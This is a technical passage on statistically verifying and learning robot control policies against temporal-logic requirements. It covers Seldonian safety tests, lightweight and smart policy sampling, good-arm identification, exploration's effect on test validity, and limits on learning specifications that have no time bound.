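Seldonian algorithms, presented by Philip Thomas and colleagues in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), build this separation into a learning program. The user states a requirement and an error level, and the program splits its data into two parts. The first step, candidate selection, uses one part to search for the solution that does best on the main objective among those predicted to pass the second step, the safety test. The safety test computes a confidence bound from the other part. The program returns the candidate only if this bound meets the requirement, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

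Candidate selection has to predict whether a policy will pass the safety test, because a policy that meets the requirement can still fail. If the robot's program reserves 181 runs for the test and allows four failures, a fast policy with p = 0.96 passes only about 15% of the time, while a slower one with p = 0.99 passes 96% of the time. Both policies are acceptable, but the slower one is the better choice. Reserving more of the data for the safety test gives good policies a better chance of passing but leaves less data for finding one.

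When the data are records of an older policy, the held-out records replace fresh runs. The program estimates how a new policy would have done by giving more weight to the runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weighted results are no longer simple successes and failures, so the test needs a different bound from the binomial one. The held-out records must also be ones the user has not consulted before, because a user who adjusts the program after each failure and tests again on the same records is using them for selection.

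### Sampling policies at random

Verification researchers often want to know the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy a specification. They can draw policies at random and test each one, but a table that lists an action for every state may not fit in memory. Legay and colleagues solved this problem with a method now called lightweight strategy sampling, which represents each policy as a single integer.

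At each step, the program joins this integer to a binary description of the current state, or of all states so far. A hash function turns the result into a seed for a random number generator, which picks the action. The same integer in the same situation always gives the same action, so the program can run one policy many times without storing it. A separate generator produces the chance events. Giving each policy its own stream of random numbers wouldn't work, because the policy's tenth action would then be the same wherever the robot was.

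*Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2014) estimates that a typical implementation can reach about 10^19 policies. That is far more than anyone can test, but far fewer than the roughly 10^60 policies for a 100-cell floor. The more serious difficulty is that good policies may be rare. If the robot succeeds only by taking one particular action in each of 20 cells, about one random policy in 10^12 takes the right action in all of them.

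Testing every sampled policy equally wastes most of the runs on poor ones. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a search in three stages, each with a fixed budget of runs per round. With a budget of 100,000, it works as follows:

1. The program draws 317 random policies and runs each of them 317 times. Suppose that the best one succeeds in 20% of its runs.
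2. It divides 1 by this best score to get the number of runs per policy, here five. It then draws 20,000 new policies, runs each five times and keeps every policy that succeeds at least once.
3. It divides 100,000 new runs equally among the survivors, drops the half with the lower scores, and repeats. As the number of policies falls, each one gets more runs.

The second stage rests on a short calculation. If a share g of all policies is near-optimal and these succeed with average probability q, then M policies with N runs each produce at least one success from a near-optimal policy with probability

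(1 − (1 − g)^M) · (1 − (1 − q)^N).

The first factor is the chance of drawing a near-optimal policy, and the second is the chance that it then succeeds at least once. With g = 1/10,000 and q = 0.2, the probability that both happen is about 3% with the 317 policies of the first stage and 58% with the 20,000 policies of the second stage, for the same number of runs.

This filter works best when even the best policies rarely succeed. If the best score is 0.95, the program runs each policy only twice, and a policy with p = 0.5 survives 75% of the time. The repeated halving then has to eliminate nearly all the weak policies. Early rounds with few runs per policy can also drop a good policy by chance, so D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues suggest discarding fewer policies in those rounds if necessary.

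The search ends once the estimates of all remaining policies are precise enough under the formula for multiple estimates. With ε = δ = 0.01 and 100,000 runs per round, this happens when three or fewer policies remain. The final estimate is trustworthy because it comes only from the last round, whose runs didn't influence which policies reached that round, and because the formula corrects for choosing the best of the remaining policies. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues mention reusing results from earlier rounds as a small possible saving, but a policy's estimate would then include any lucky scores that helped it survive those rounds.

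On a model of a wireless network, smart sampling needed 1.2 million runs for each estimate. Plain sampling had needed about 270 million, with 67,937 runs for each of 4,000 policies. Both methods gave estimates very close to the true values, which a conventional model checker could calculate.

A second version of the program tests whether any policy reaches a threshold θ. It can finish early by pooling the runs of all its candidates, because if their average success probability is above θ, at least one must be above θ. This can show that the task is feasible, but it doesn't identify a policy to deploy. On one network model where the true value was 0.86, the program took 0.5 seconds for a threshold of 0.5 and 2.9 seconds for 0.9, but 737 seconds for 0.85. In the published pseudocode, each round divides the full error level among the remaining policies, so the total error over several rounds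 can exceed the stated level. Dividing the error level among the rounds as well would prevent this.

Smart sampling certifies the performance of the policy it finds, but not that this policy is optimal. On a model of a self-stabilising protocol, where near-optimal policies seem to be very rare, several estimates differed from the true optimum by more than the stated precision. The estimates were still useful as one-sided bounds. With the stated confidence, the estimate for the best policy found exceeds the true maximum by at most ε, although it may be far below that maximum.

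As with repeated restarts, the chance that a search has missed a good policy depends on how common good policies are. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019) make the same point in general terms in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*. If m of n options are good, about n/m random draws give a reasonable chance of finding one, but the searcher usually doesn't know m. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues note that computing the probability of drawing an optimal policy essentially means solving the original problem. For trained robots, earlier training runs can give a rough estimate of the share of good policies, provided the new runs use the same method and environment.

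### Weighing several objectives

If an operator cares about energy use as well as success, no single policy is best. The useful answer is the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs in which neither quantity can be improved without worsening the other. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues extend policy sampling to this problem.

The program runs each policy and computes a confidence interval for every objective. Together, these intervals form a box around the policy's estimated performance. The intervals for one policy come from the same runs and aren't independent, so the program must use a Bonferroni correction to split the allowed error within a box. A Šidák correction would be valid between policies, but the program uses Bonferroni there too because it is simpler and almost as efficient.

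If all boxes contain the true values, each policy performs at least as well as the worst corner of its box. An operator can also reach any point between two such corners by randomly choosing which of the two policies to use for each run. The region that these corners span is therefore achievable with probability at least 1 − δ. The search may have missed a better policy, so the best corners don't give an outer limit. The worst and best corners would enclose the true front only if the program sampled forever and eventually drew every policy.

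When the total number of runs is fixed, the program uses half of them for a search that discards unpromising policies. It uses the other half for fresh runs of the remaining policies, dividing the error level among them. In tests on 40 benchmark problems, replacing discarded policies with newly drawn ones was the most successful approach, giving the best result on 28 of the 37 problems that had a unique winner. Starting with 3,333 policies and 30 runs each usually worked better than starting with 100 policies and 1,000 runs each, so trying more policies mattered more than estimating each one precisely at the start.

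The method was fast but sometimes inaccurate. For one scheduling problem with 10.7 million states, a conventional model checker took 15 minutes and the sampling program took at most 13 seconds. But the worst point on the sampled front was off by a factor of between 7 and 19, depending on the settings. The program also did badly on a problem in which someone moves bottles from one place to another and risks dropping one whenever they carry more than one at a time. An optimal policy always carries a single bottle, and random sampling is unlikely to find such a policy.

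### Stopping at the first good candidate

A tester can also decide after every run which candidate to run next. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown odds, and each candidate is an arm. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (Kano, Honda and colleagues, 2017) studies the version closest to the robot operator's problem. An arm is good if its average result is at least a given threshold, and the algorithm must report good arms as soon as it can identify them with error probability at most δ. It doesn't have to find the best arm, so it doesn't spend runs deciding whether 0.990 is better than 0.989.

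Their algorithm, HDoC, uses one rule for choosing the next candidate and another for accepting it. Let p̂ be a candidate's share of successes in its n runs so far, and t the number of runs of all candidates together. HDoC next runs the candidate with the highest value of

p̂ + √(ln t / (2n)).

The second term is large for candidates with few runs. After 1,000 runs in total, a candidate with 36 successes in 40 scores 1.19 and one with 194 in 200 scores 1.10. HDoC therefore runs the first one again, although its success rate is lower. It accepts a candidate when the lower bound

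p̂ − √(ln(4Mn²/δ) / (2n))

reaches the threshold, and discards a candidate when the corresponding upper bound falls below it.

The acceptance rule keeps the total error below δ with two corrections. The factor M divides the error among the candidates, and the factor n² divides each candidate's share among all possible sample sizes in a convergent series. Kano and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't depend on how candidates are chosen, so a poor choice wastes runs but doesn't make a false pass more likely.

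The number of runs needed to find the first good candidate depends mainly on the gap Δ between the best candidate's success probability and the threshold. As δ becomes small, the expected number is at most about ln(1/δ)/(2Δ²), so halving the gap quadruples this bound. The other candidates add a term that grows only with ln ln(1/δ), because HDoC soon concentrates its runs on the most promising one.

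With fifty candidate policies for the robot, HDoC's acceptance rule needs about 8,200 runs to accept one whose observed success rate is 0.99, and about 5,070 even if every run succeeds. The Bonferroni test needs 135 runs, all successful. Some of the difference comes from allowing the test to stop at any time, but most comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when p is close to 1.

Kano and colleagues believe that a better algorithm could replace 2Δ² with the relative entropy

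d(p, θ) = p · ln(p/θ) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − θ)).

When a gambler bets against θ with the ideal fixed bet, the logarithm of the gambler's capital also grows by this amount per run on average. A tester can therefore keep HDoC's rule for choosing candidates and accept a candidate when the capital of the gambler betting on its runs reaches M/δ, which is 1,000 here. The table compares the two acceptance rules for fifty candidates.

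| Success rate | HDoC's acceptance rule | Betting, average with the ideal fixed bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8,200 | 280 |
| 0.98 | 15,300 | 570 |
| 0.97 | 36,600 | 1,400 |
| 0.96 | 161,000 | 6,100 |

In practice the tester doesn't know the ideal bet and will need somewhat more runs. But the number of runs rises equally steeply near the threshold in both columns, so training a policy to meet the threshold with a comfortable margin can save more runs than improving the search.

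*lil'HDoC* (Tsai, Tsai and Lin, 2024) improves HDoC for gaps below 0.01. It runs every candidate several times at the start and then uses a bound based on the law of the iterated logarithm, whose width shrinks for large n like √(ln ln n / n) instead of √(ln n / n). In a test with six arms whose success rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.007 and a threshold of 0.004, lil'HDoC needed 43% fewer samples than HDoC to classify all the arms and 32% fewer to find the first good one. LUCB-G, an older rule that Kano and colleagues used for comparison, found the first good arm sooner than either. Tsai and colleagues note that the gain is small when a task needs few samples, because the new bound has a larger constant. lil'HDoC would therefore help little with a robot at 0.99.

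Finding a good policy takes far fewer runs than proving that there is none. In *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*, Jourdan and Réda (2023) calculate the smallest possible number of samples for normally distributed results as δ approaches zero. If good arms (here, policies) exist, this number depends only on the one furthest above the threshold. If none exist, the algorithm has to rule out each arm, and the samples needed for each add up. For yes-or-no runs with δ = 0.05, the same reasoning gives roughly 120 runs to confirm a single policy with p = 0.99, and about 150,000 to rule out fifty policies with p = 0.94.

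When at least one candidate's observed success rate is above the threshold, the APGAI algorithm runs the candidate with the strongest evidence of being good. Otherwise, it runs the one with the weakest evidence of being bad. It can return its current best guess at any time, and the chance that this guess is wrong falls exponentially with the number of runs. The rate depends on the unknown gaps between the candidates' true success rates and the threshold, so an operator who wants a guarantee at the 5% level still has to add a stopping rule with its own confidence bound.

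## How does exploration affect which policies pass and what a pass means?

A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimated value, called the greedy action, never learns whether another action would have worked better. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the robot explore. In the simplest scheme, the robot takes a random action with probability η, the exploration rate, at each step and the greedy action otherwise. When training ends, the operator usually turns off the random actions and deploys the greedy policy.

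### Training episodes measure a different policy

If each step takes a random action with probability η = 0.1, a 50-step episode contains no random actions with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For the robot's full 200 steps, the probability is below one in a billion. With four actions, a random choice matches the greedy one a quarter of the time, but still only 2% of 50-step episodes follow the greedy policy throughout. The success rate during training is therefore that of the exploring policy, which has its own satisfaction probability p.

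The success rate during training often understates the greedy policy's success rate. Suppose the greedy policy has p = 0.99 and each random action leads to a hazard with probability 0.02. Over 200 steps at η = 0.1, the robot survives its random actions with probability (1 − 0.1 × 0.02)^200 = 0.67, so the training success rate is about 66%. Lowering η to 0.01 raises it to about 95%, which still makes a policy that succeeds 99% of the time look borderline.

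The success rate during training can also be higher than the greedy policy's. For example, a greedy policy might steer the robot into a corner in 10% of runs, where it pushes against the wall until time runs out. During training, a random action can free it. If 10% of actions are random and one of the four possible actions leads out of the corner, the robot escapes with probability 0.025 per step, which gives it a 92% chance of escaping within 100 steps. If nothing else goes wrong, the exploring policy succeeds in about 99% of runs and the greedy policy in 90%.

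Keeping only the episodes without a random action leaves far too many early failures in the sample, because short episodes are more likely to qualify. An episode that ends in a hazard at step 5 contains no random action 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% for one that reaches the goal at step 50. It is simpler to freeze the policy, set η to zero and run it again. An operator who plans to deploy the policy with random actions should test it in that form.

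### Why training runs can't double as test runs

Even without random actions, training runs would be poor evidence about the final policy. The policy changes as it learns, so the runs come from many policies with different values of p. The final policy also depends on the results of those runs. If the robot happened not to slip in a corridor during training, it learned to prefer that corridor, so reusing the same runs as a test would tend to overestimate the final policy's p.

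This can happen when training a single policy, even if no one chooses among candidates. Suppose the robot's route has ten junctions, each with two corridors, and the robot slips into a hazard with probability 1% in any corridor. During training it tries every corridor 100 times, then at each junction prefers the one where it slipped less often. The preferred corridors have an average recorded slip rate of about 0.5%, because the robot chose them for their low counts. Using that rate for all ten junctions gives an estimate of about 0.95 for p, but the true value is 0.99^10 = 0.90. The robot has in effect picked one of 2^10 = 1,024 equally good policies by its training score.

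The 100 trials of each corridor were valid data. An action's outcomes follow the same transition probabilities whichever policy chose it, so a program can use training data to bound those probabilities if it corrects for the number of bounds and for stopping early. But it can't treat whole training episodes as runs of the final policy.

### Reinforcing the actions that occur in successful runs

The program of Henriques and colleagues explores with a policy that assigns a probability to every action in every state. It starts with equal probabilities and alternates between evaluation and improvement. In the evaluation phase it samples N runs and counts, for each state s and action a, how many runs that took a in s satisfied the formula (R⁺) and how many did not (R⁻). The estimated quality of the action is

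Q̂(s, a) = R⁺ / (R⁺ + R⁻).

The improvement phase first computes a target. The action with the highest quality receives a share 1 − w of the probability, and all actions, including the best, divide the remaining w in proportion to their qualities. The quantity 1 − w is the greediness parameter. The new policy then mixes the target t with the old policy σ:

σ_new(s, a) = h · σ(s, a) + (1 − h) · t(s, a).

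The history parameter h determines how much of the old policy survives, and Henriques and colleagues found 0.5 to be a good general value.

If the detour at a junction has quality 0.9 and the direct route 0.6, with w = 0.2 and h = 0.5, the target for the detour is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9/1.5 = 0.92. The detour's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.71 after one update and to 0.815 after two, and it approaches 0.92 if the qualities stay the same.

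Henriques and colleagues state that, with accurate qualities, an update never makes the policy worse. This holds in the example because the policy starts below the target. A policy that already took the detour 99% of the time would drop to 95.5%, so the claim holds only if the policy is no greedier than the target.

The update keeps a share h of each action's old probability, so no action's probability falls to zero, but it can become very small. With h = 0.5, an action that starts at 0.25 falls to about 0.00024 if every run through it fails for ten rounds. If each round then visits that state 2,000 times, the program would try the action at least once in about 39% of rounds. An action that succeeds only when many later choices are also right can lose most of its probability this way early in training, while those later choices are still random.

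Restarting gives such actions another chance, but Legay and colleagues warn that too many samples in the inner learning loop can narrow the search. Every restart begins from the same uniform policy, so restarts differ only through chance in the sampled runs. Suppose that under the uniform policy, the action that leads to the best policy has quality 0.30 and a rival has 0.32. With 100 runs through each action, the first action gets the higher estimated quality about 38% of the time. With 5,000 runs through each, it does so only 1.5% of the time. If the first round alone decided which action the learner favored, at least one of ten restarts would favor the first action about 99% of the time with 100 runs per action and 14% with 5,000.

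Henriques and colleagues usually used 30 rounds of 2,000 runs each, with up to 250 rounds and 5,000 runs per round for harder problems. They found that setting the number of runs per round to about 65 times the number of rounds worked well overall. More rounds with fewer runs each would let the program focus on promising regions sooner, but would make its estimates noisier.

According to Henriques and colleagues, switching to a deterministic policy before the final test matters significantly in practice. If the exploring policy takes the best action with probability 0.92 at each of 20 junctions, it does so at all of them only 19% of the time. If the program stops during learning, the exploring policy's successes can show that some policy exceeds the threshold, since random policies count too, but those runs did not test the deterministic version.

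The final test can pass a good policy only if this search finds it, and the search works better on some problems than others. On a model of 100 processes competing for a shared resource, with about 10^31 states, the best policy it found had an estimated probability of 0.987, compared with an exact maximum of 0.988. It was less reliable on a planning problem with two robots on a 75 × 75 grid. At a threshold of 0.99, only some of the five executions found a policy above the threshold, although each could restart ten times. On unstructured, randomly generated MDPs, the best policies after five hours typically reached a probability of about 0.2, while the optimum was above 0.6 in most cases.

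### Learning a model and trusting only the real system

If a tester can send inputs to a system and observe its outputs but can't see its states, a program can alternate between learning an approximate MDP from recorded runs and computing the best policy for that MDP. The search by Shijubo and colleagues does this, using each new policy to collect more runs for learning the next model.

Mixing random actions with the current policy keeps such a search from staying in the part of the system it has already explored. Suppose the robot must make three particular moves to leave its starting room. With four actions to choose from, purely random runs begin with those moves 1.6% of the time. Once the program has learned the moves, it can follow the current policy three quarters of the time and choose at random otherwise, deciding between the two at each step. More than half of the runs then begin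 with the three moves, so the same number of runs yields about 34 times as much data from beyond the room.

The program can reduce the random share from round to round. If the share starts at 75% and falls by 5% of its value each round, it is below 4% by round 60. The program then explores widely in the early rounds and refines the current policy in the later ones.

To decide when to stop, the program can compare the actions that successive policies would choose in the states it visits. If they agree at least 99% of the time for several rounds, the search has probably settled, but this doesn't show that the policy is optimal or that it meets the threshold. Reducing the share of random actions also helps produce agreement, because the program then visits few new states that could change its choices. If two opening moves are equally good, successive policies may keep switching between them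 and never appear to settle.

The learned model also gives a probability of success, but that figure can be much too high because the program chose the best policy for the model, errors included, much as the robot chose the corridors with lucky slip counts. The final evaluation must therefore be done on the real system, with exploration switched off. Estimating p to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes 26,492 runs by Okamoto's bound. Subtracting 0.01 from the estimate also gives a lower bound on the best possible policy's probability of success.

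The program may still choose random inputs during this evaluation if the real system produces an output that the model doesn't contain, because the policy then has no action to propose. In that case, the measured p applies to the policy together with its fallback rule. A developer who changed the rule before deployment, for example to make the system stand still, would need to test the new combination separately.

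### Bounds that guide exploration and decide the verdict

Exploration can also concentrate on actions whose value is still uncertain. Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020) do this in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* to test whether any policy in an unknown MDP satisfies a formula with probability above θ. They compute a confidence interval for each action, use its upper end to choose what to sample next, and use both ends to decide whether such a policy exists.

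With one step left, the problem is a multi-armed bandit in which each action is an arm. An action tried N times has the interval

Q̂ ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)),

where δ is the error level for that action. Choosing the highest upper end can favour a little-tried action over one with a higher success rate, as in HDoC. The verdict is "yes" once any action's lower bound exceeds θ and "no" once every upper bound is below it.

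With more steps, the program works backwards from the deadline. Let V_h(s) be the best attainable probability of success from state s with h steps left. For unsettled states,

Q_{h+1}(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · V_h(s′), summed over the next states s′,

where T is the transition probability, and V_{h+1}(s) is the largest Q_{h+1}(s, a) over all actions. The program replaces T by observed frequencies and V_h by its lower or upper bound, and then widens the result by another half-width at each step. For simplicity, Wang and colleagues draw a sample from every unsettled state in each round, but ordinary runs would also work if they tried the relevant actions often enough in each of these states.

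The half-widths add up over the steps of a run, so long tasks need many samples. With 100 cells, four actions and 200 steps, the robot's 5% error level must cover 80,000 combinations of cell, action and step. If the robot typically takes 50 steps to reach the goal, the lower bound for the whole run is about 50 half-widths below the estimate. Reducing that gap to 0.02 would take about 47 million samples of each action in each relevant cell. By contrast, testing one frozen policy against the robot's threshold can take as few as 59 runs.

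Wang and colleagues tested the method on ten random MDPs and nine versions of a program that adds two dice. With an error level of 5%, they ran each test on the random MDPs 100 times and each dice test ten times, and all the answers were correct. The thresholds were at least 0.05 away from the true values, and the bounded tasks had at most ten steps, so the experiments don't show how the method performs when the threshold is closer to the true value or the task is longer.

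In the bounded tests, showing that some policy exceeds the threshold was 3 to 100 times faster than showing that none does. On the largest random MDP, where the true maximum was 0.167, the program took 390 rounds on average to find that some policy exceeds 0.08, and about 31,000 to establish that none exceeds 0.26. Showing that no policy exceeds the threshold requires ruling out every one, as in the search for a good arm.

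The correctness proof applies the Hoeffding intervals as if the stopping round had been fixed in advance, which is the same gap as in the unplanned extensions of the robot's test. No error appeared, probably because these intervals are wide, but a strict guarantee would require confidence sequences.

The verdict concerns the best attainable probability in the environment and does not certify the policy that was exploring. That policy follows the highest upper bounds, so it tries actions that might turn out badly. An operator who extracts a policy from the final estimates still needs fresh runs to test it.

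For a formula with no time limit, the program uses a step limit H and gradually raises it. The probability of success within H steps never decreases as H increases, so a lower bound above θ at any H shows that the probability without a limit is also above θ. If an upper bound is below θ at one H, the probability could still exceed θ at a larger H. The program therefore also checks the formula's negation, using the regions where the outcome is already certain. Finding these regions requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

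The truncation rule raises H by one when, in every state, the action with the highest upper bound also has the highest lower bound, because the choice of action is then clear enough for that number of steps. To keep the total error bounded, the h-th step can receive a share (1 − λ)λ^(h−1) of the error level, with λ between 0 and 1. On the larger random MDPs, H hardly rose above 1, but on the dice programs it averaged between about 70 and 630 at the end. Wang and colleagues attribute this to loops with only one available action, where the rule raises H after every round.

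### Letting the specification guide exploration

A robot that explores based on uncertainty alone can end up in places that have nothing to do with its task. The formula is a better guide to where to explore. A program can translate it into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks how much of the task a run has completed. For ¬hazard U goal, the automaton's three states are "still travelling", "succeeded" and "failed". The automaton for a task with several destinations has more states, and the learner works with every combination of automaton state and position.

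Kantaros and Wang (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, use the automaton to bias some of the robot's exploratory actions. They divide the exploration rate into two parts, η = η_r + η_b. At each step the robot takes

- the greedy action with probability 1 − η,
- a random action with probability η_r,
- and an action that should advance the task with probability η_b.

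To find the last of these, the program identifies the automaton states one transition closer to completion and the positions that would trigger that transition. It then finds the shortest paths to those positions on the map learned so far, avoiding positions that would move the automaton elsewhere. If several paths are equally short, it takes the one with the highest product of estimated transition probabilities. The robot then tries the action most likely to reach the first position on that path.

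In Kantaros and Wang's example, a robot stands in the middle of a corridor with an exit three moves away on either side. The moves to the right succeed with probabilities 0.51, 0.9 and 1, and those to the left with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The products are 0.459 and 0.324, so the biased action is a move to the right. If one exit is two moves away with a product of 0.49 and the other is four moves away with a product of 1, the bias favours the nearer exit even though the robot is certain to reach the farther one. The biased action is meant to produce useful experience, from which the greedy policy can learn the safer route, and Kantaros and Wang don't claim that it is the best action.

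They compared this scheme with three others: purely random exploration, an upper-confidence-bound rule, and the Boltzmann method, which chooses actions with higher estimated values more often. On a 10 × 10 grid, the other three usually matched it eventually. The differences were largest on a 50 × 50 grid, and the table gives the average satisfaction probabilities on that grid after similar training times.

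| Task on the 50 × 50 grid | Two milder settings of the bias | Other exploration methods |
|---|---|---|
| Visit several places, some in a fixed order | 0.58 and 0.71 | close to 0 |
| Visit five places | 0.55 and 0.64 | below 0.05 |
| Patrol several places indefinitely | 0.51 and 0.45 | below 0.2 |
| Complete either of two tours | 0.71 and 0.78 | 0.6 with Boltzmann |

A third setting with stronger bias failed on the first three tasks but did best on the fourth, with 0.80. Kantaros and Wang suspect it failed because it followed one promising path and left too much of the grid unexplored. The right amount of bias therefore depends on the task. A developer who tries several settings and keeps the best score is again selecting among candidates.

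Kantaros and Wang calculated the satisfaction probabilities from the true transition probabilities, so each policy's figure has no sampling error. They then averaged these figures over all starting positions and five training runs. With an average of 0.71, three of the five policies might have reached 0.95, or none might have. The comparison is good evidence that biased exploration learns faster on these grids, but it doesn't certify any particular policy.

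The environment also limits how well any policy can perform. For the first task on the 10 × 10 grid, the best possible average over starting positions was 0.916. If an operator required 0.95 from a random starting position, every candidate would fall short however well the robot explored, so any pass would be false.

Another approach adds rewards for progress without changing how the learner chooses actions. A learner normally receives a reward only when the automaton reaches an accepting state, which may take a long sequence of correct actions. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (Bagatella, Krause and Martius, 2024) treats the automaton as a small random process and calculates how valuable each of its states is. The paper's method, DRL², also rewards the learner when the automaton moves to a more valuable state.

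Suppose the robot must visit a charger and then the goal, and touching a hazard ends the task in failure. The program starts with equal probabilities that the automaton stays in its current state, advances or fails. Failure has value 0, so each stage has half the value of the next. If the completed task has value 10, the state after the charger has value 5 and the initial state 2.5. Reaching the charger then gives an immediate reward of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, staying in the same automaton state gives 0, and touching a hazard before reaching the charger gives −2.5.

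The initial assumption is deliberately optimistic, since the robot may need hundreds of steps to reach the charger. This assumption gives the robot a useful signal from the first episode, and the program corrects the assumed probabilities as data arrive. The added reward is always a difference between the values of two states, so moving back and forth between them earns nothing overall. Bagatella and colleagues prove that a policy optimal with the added rewards is also optimal without them, provided the policy keeps returning to accepting states.

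DRL² has been applied to problems ranging from small tables of states to high-dimensional continuous systems. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and training on such systems may not find one. Maximising even the original reward optimises only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. The operator therefore can't tell from a rising reward curve whether p has passed 0.95.

### Better exploration can make a pass more or less credible

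Exploration changes both how many candidate policies are good and how bad the others are. If the share of good candidates rises and the others stay the same, a policy that passes is more likely to be good, even though the test hasn't changed.

A better training method can also lower the share of good policies among those that pass. Suppose an old method produces one good policy in 100, with p = 0.98, and the rest have p = 0.90. A new method doubles the share of good policies to one in 50 and raises the rest to p = 0.94. Among policies that pass the 59-run test, the share of good ones falls from 61% to 19%, because policies with p = 0.94 pass much more often than those with p = 0.90. An operator who adopts the new method should also use a longer test.

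Undirected search tends to produce policies that fall just short of the required satisfaction probability when the easy part of the task is enough to reach 0.94 and the last few points require an unusual route. More episodes then yield more of these policies, each of which could pass the test by chance. Exploration that finds the unusual route can produce policies that meet the requirement, which another hundred restarts of the undirected search may not do.

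The operator can check the supply of candidate policies directly by drawing some at random and giving each 500 fresh runs. For a policy with p = 0.94, the standard error is then about 0.01, small enough to distinguish a supply clustered near 0.94 from one with many policies near 0.98. If the exploration method changes, earlier estimates of the supply are out of date.

### When test results decide where training continues

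Deep statistical model checking applies statistical model checking to neural-network policies. Some training methods based on it pause for evaluation stages that test the current policy from many starting positions, then train more from those where it did badly. This directs exploration towards weaknesses that average results can hide.

Suppose the robot succeeds with probability 0.99 from 90% of its starting cells and 0.6 from the rest. Its overall p is 0.951, so it meets the requirement even though it fails 40% of the time from one cell in ten. If a program starts half of the following episodes in the difficult cells, those cells get five times their normal share of training. The success rate in those episodes is about 80% at first, but this reflects the new mix of starting cells, not deployment conditions.

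Test runs can become unrepresentative in the same way. If the tester also starts half the evaluation runs in the difficult cells, they have to weight the two groups by 0.9 and 0.1 to estimate p. The weighted result is not a simple count of successes, so the 59-run rule doesn't apply. For the final test, the tester should draw starting cells as they will occur in deployment. If the operator cares about every cell, each cell needs its own requirement.

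Repeated stages can also make training look more effective than it is. Suppose a robot succeeds with probability 0.95 from each of 100 starting cells, and each cell is tested 20 times. Chance alone will produce three or more failures in about seven or eight cells, whose average score will be about 84%. If those cells are chosen for further training and it has no effect, new runs from them will still succeed 95% of the time on average. To measure the benefit of the extra training, the program can run both the old and new policies again from those cells and compare the results, leaving out the runs used to choose the cells.

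If the program stops training at the first stage that the policy passes, the stages also become repeated tests. A policy that stays at p = 0.94 through 20 stages, each with a fresh 59-run test, passes at least one of them 41% of the time. The tester can divide the 5% error level among the stages, or use the stages only to guide training and reserve the whole 5% for one final test. If the stages only guide training, they can be as short and as unevenly distributed as the developer likes, as long as the policy doesn't change after the final test begins.

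## What can finite runs show about specifications with no time limit?

The robot's formula allows 200 steps, so a tester can determine whether each run satisfies it. Other requirements have no deadline. A patrol robot should stay out of hazards for as long as it operates, written G ¬hazard. A delivery robot should eventually reach its goal and avoid hazards until then, written ¬hazard U goal.

Suppose a patrol robot with a fixed policy has two states, "safe" and "hazard", and moves from safe to hazard with an unknown probability q at each step. If q is 0, the robot stays safe forever with probability 1. If q is positive, it stays safe for n steps with probability (1 − q)^n, which falls towards 0 as n grows, so the probability of staying safe forever is 0, however small q is. After 10,000 safe steps, the tester can be 95% confident that q is below 0.0003, but can't tell whether it is exactly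 0. More safe steps lower this bound but never rule out every positive value.

We can use the same data to draw conclusions about a limited period. If q is below 0.0003, the robot stays safe for 200 steps with probability at least 0.94.

What a finite run can show depends on the formula. A run that touches a hazard violates G ¬hazard, but no finite run can show that the robot will always stay safe. A run that reaches the goal without touching a hazard satisfies ¬hazard U goal, so the delivery robot can pass an ordinary test of this formula. The tester stops each run at a step chosen in advance and counts unfinished runs as failures. If 59 runs all succeed, p is at least 0.95 with 95% confidence, even though the formula has no deadline. For a formula such as GF charger ("the robot returns to the charger again and again"), no finite run can show either that it holds or that it fails.

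### Why no number of samples is enough

The same difficulty affects learning. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, call a formula LTL-PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a single algorithm can learn it in every MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of sampled transitions may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

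They prove that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps within which every run either satisfies or violates it. The robot's 200-step formula is finitary, but G ¬hazard, ¬hazard U goal and GF charger are not.

The proof uses pairs of MDPs that a learner can't tell apart. In the simplest pair, the robot begins in a start state and has two actions, A and B. In one MDP, A leads to the goal with probability q, B leads to a pit with probability q, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The other MDP swaps the goal and the pit. In either MDP, a robot that keeps choosing the action that can lead to the goal reaches it with probability 1, and one that keeps choosing the other action never does.

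Until the robot leaves the start state, both MDPs produce the same data. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, because any policy's success probabilities in the two MDPs add up to 1, so they can't both be close to 1. Without having seen an exit, the learner therefore fails at least half the time in at least one of the MDPs. After N samples, it has seen no exit with probability at least (1 − q)^N. Keeping the error within δ requires

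½(1 − q)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − q).

For δ = 0.05, this is 230 samples if q is 0.01, 2,302 if q is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if q is one in a million. All of these MDPs have three states and two actions, so no formula based on ε, δ and the size of the MDP can bound N.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each such formula has an endless repeating pattern, and an event at any point in it can reverse the verdict. For G ¬hazard, the pattern is "safe, safe, safe, …", which satisfies the formula, but a hazard at any point would violate it. For ¬hazard U goal, the robot wanders safely forever, which violates the formula, but reaching the goal at any point would satisfy it. They label the states of the two MDPs to match the pattern and the event, which turns the learning problem for that formula into the one above.

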